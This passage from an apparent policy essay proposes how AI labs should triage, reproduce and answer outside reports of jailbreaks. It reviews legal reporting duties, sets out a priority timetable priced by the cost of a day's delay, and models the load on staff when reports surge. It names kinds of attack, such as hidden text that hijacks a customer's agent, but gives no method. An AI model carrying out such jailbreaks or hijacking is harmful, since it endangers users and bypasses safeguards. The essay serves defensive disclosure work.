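An ordinary jailbreak report wouldn't trigger any of these duties. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 mostly covers harm that has already happened, along with theft of a model and loss of control over one. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Jailbreaking a chatbot in your own session probably doesn't meet that test, but hijacking a customer's agent with hidden text might, if the agent is part of a product that the Act covers.

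These laws also don't give outside reporters a right to an answer. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, but it sets no deadline for replying. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks through an internal channel, but it doesn't require any response to outsiders who raise the same concerns. Members of the public can, however, report critical safety incidents to the state.

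The legal deadlines still give labs a reason to assess reports quickly. They generally run from when the company learns of the event, and the first sign may be an outsider's email. But a company might also conclude that it is safer not to investigate too closely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same incentive in liability law. Regulators could weaken it by asking when the first report arrived as well as when the company confirmed it.

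Anthropic has voluntarily promised to do more. It says it will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the relevant parts of the US government without waiting for anyone to be harmed, but it doesn't define "quickly."

### What carries over to jailbreaks

A lab can often protect users faster than a software company can. People don't install an online service, as ISO notes, so a new classifier can take effect for everyone at once. Anthropic had one ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order, less than a quarter of Chromium's average repair time. The comparison is skewed in Anthropic's favor because it was handling a single emergency with its main product off the market. With longer testing, the classifier might also have blocked fewer harmless requests. But labs can take some measures within hours, such as searching their logs for the technique or suspending accounts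 that use it.

Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A reporter who has to wait for a complete fix before publishing may therefore wait forever, so labs should let reporters publish after a set period instead.

When CERT/CC publishes an unpatched software flaw, customers can turn off the affected feature or disconnect the machine, but the public can't protect itself in these ways from a published jailbreak. After 45 or 90 days, a lab should therefore allow publication of the general description that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, but the prompt should stay private for longer. Under the older software norms they favor, researchers accepted an embargo of a few months and could privately warn other affected parties during that time.

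Reproducing a jailbreak can take longer than reproducing a bug, especially if it rarely works. Suppose a lab needs 300 attempts and runs 20 at a time. This takes 15 minutes if each attempt is a one-minute message, but seven and a half hours if each is a half-hour agent task. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will also produce about six false positives, which will take a specialist another two hours to check at 20 minutes each.

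Even the slow case takes less than two working days. A lab that needs three weeks has probably spent most of that time waiting for a specialist or for missing details from the reporter. A lab should ask for the conversation, the model version and the number of attempts in its first reply, because if it waits until the sixth day to ask, it can't expect to finish in a week.

### A proposed timetable

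The timetable proposed here depends on the cost of a day's delay, which is the chance that a report is real multiplied by the harm the lab could prevent in a day. Suppose, again for illustration, that the avoidable loss is $10 million for the chemical weapon claim, $300,000 for a technique that hijacks customers' agents, and $500 for the bank email, and that each loss builds up evenly over 30 days.

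| Claim | Cost per day if certainly real | If 50% likely | If 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave (chemical weapon) | $333,000 | $167,000 | $3,300 |
| Serious (hijacked agents) | $10,000 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Minor (bank email) | $17 | $8 | $0.17 |

A grave claim with almost no support is nearly as urgent as a serious one that is half proven. More evidence should move a serious report up the queue, but a minor one should stay at the back even if it is certainly true. If only one unsupported grave claim in 10,000 is real, as in the earlier example, a day's delay costs about $33. Once a quick look has found nothing credible, the claim can wait behind the serious ones.

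The same figures show when a lab should act before it is sure a claim is real. If a tighter classifier again costs users $5,000 a day, a temporary block is worthwhile when a serious claim is more than 50% likely to be real, or when a grave one is more than 1.5% likely to be.

| Clock | Urgent: credible grave claims and well-supported serious ones | Standard: other serious claims | Routine: minor claims |
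|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Automatic at once, from a person within 4 hours | Automatic at once, from a person within 3 days | Automatic at once |
| First assessment | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
| Severity decision | A provisional range in 24 hours, a decision in 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Mitigation | Temporary measures as soon as they are worth their cost | A decision within 30 days | No deadline, but the lab says whether it plans a change |
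| Permission to publish | A general description after 90 days at the latest | A general description after 45 days at the latest | Full details once the assessment is complete |

The 24-hour targets require staff who can work nights and weekends, which at least Anthropic should have with its new monitoring team. Seven days leaves time for 300 attempts and one exchange with the reporter. A month is acceptable for minor reports because the delay costs at most $500 in total, though reporters will dislike the wait. The publication limits are based on those of CERT/CC and Project Zero, and a lab can shorten them once it has a working mitigation.

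The time for each target is counted from when the report arrives, even if the report later moves to another team. If the lab is waiting for the reporter, it should record that time separately instead of restarting the count. When new evidence moves a report into a faster column, the time for the faster targets is counted from that move. Like CISA's, these targets are not binding. A lab that expects to miss one should tell the reporter beforehand and give a new date.

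An urgent first assessment will sometimes have to be "we haven't reproduced this in 300 attempts, and we're still trying." That answer is useful because the reporter learns that someone competent has looked, and may reply with a missing detail.

### The timetable in a surge

Suppose a lab receives 100 reports a day, of which one is urgent, nine are standard and 90 are routine. Sorting takes five minutes per report. After that, an urgent report takes four more hours, a standard one takes one more hour, and a routine one needs no more work. The total is about 21 hours a day. A team of five people who each work six productive hours a day has 30 hours available, so it can meet the targets.

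Suppose volume rises by 334%, as Bugcrowd's did in March 2026, and the mix stays the same. The lab would get 434 reports a day, and sorting alone would take 36 hours. The team would miss even its targets for urgent reports, because it couldn't find those reports in time.

If software does the sorting, the team can still handle the urgent reports, which take about 17 hours a day. That leaves less than 13 hours for that day's 39 standard reports, so the backlog grows by about 26 a day, and standard reports that arrive from the fourth day onward miss the seven-day target. After three weeks, about 555 reports are waiting. Once volume returns to normal, the team needs roughly another month to catch up, even if software keeps sorting the routine reports.

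So the lab can meet the timetable for urgent reports only if it can automate the sorting, and it can't meet it for standard reports. People should still check a sample of the reports the software labels routine, since a serious one among them could wait a month. The lab should also use its automatic acknowledgement to tell people who file standard reports about the delay, a change it can make at no cost.

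More staff would help. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Doubling this triage team would give it 60 hours a day for 56 hours of work, which is barely enough because queues grow quickly when a team is busy 94% of the time. Grouping duplicates could help as much. If the surge came from one jailbreak that had spread online, and two-thirds of the standard reports described it, grouping them would cut the work to about 30 hours, roughly what the original team can do.

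Ars Technica's *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* describes how some companies suspended their whole programs. A lab that did the same could shut out urgent reports too. During a surge, it can instead stop paying for routine reports, or stop accepting them, and keep the urgent channel open.

The lab should also publish its response times separately for each column, because an overall figure can mislead during a surge. Of the 434 daily reports, about 390 are routine, and software can close most of them within minutes. The lab could then announce that it had answered 90% of reports on time even if every standard report was late.
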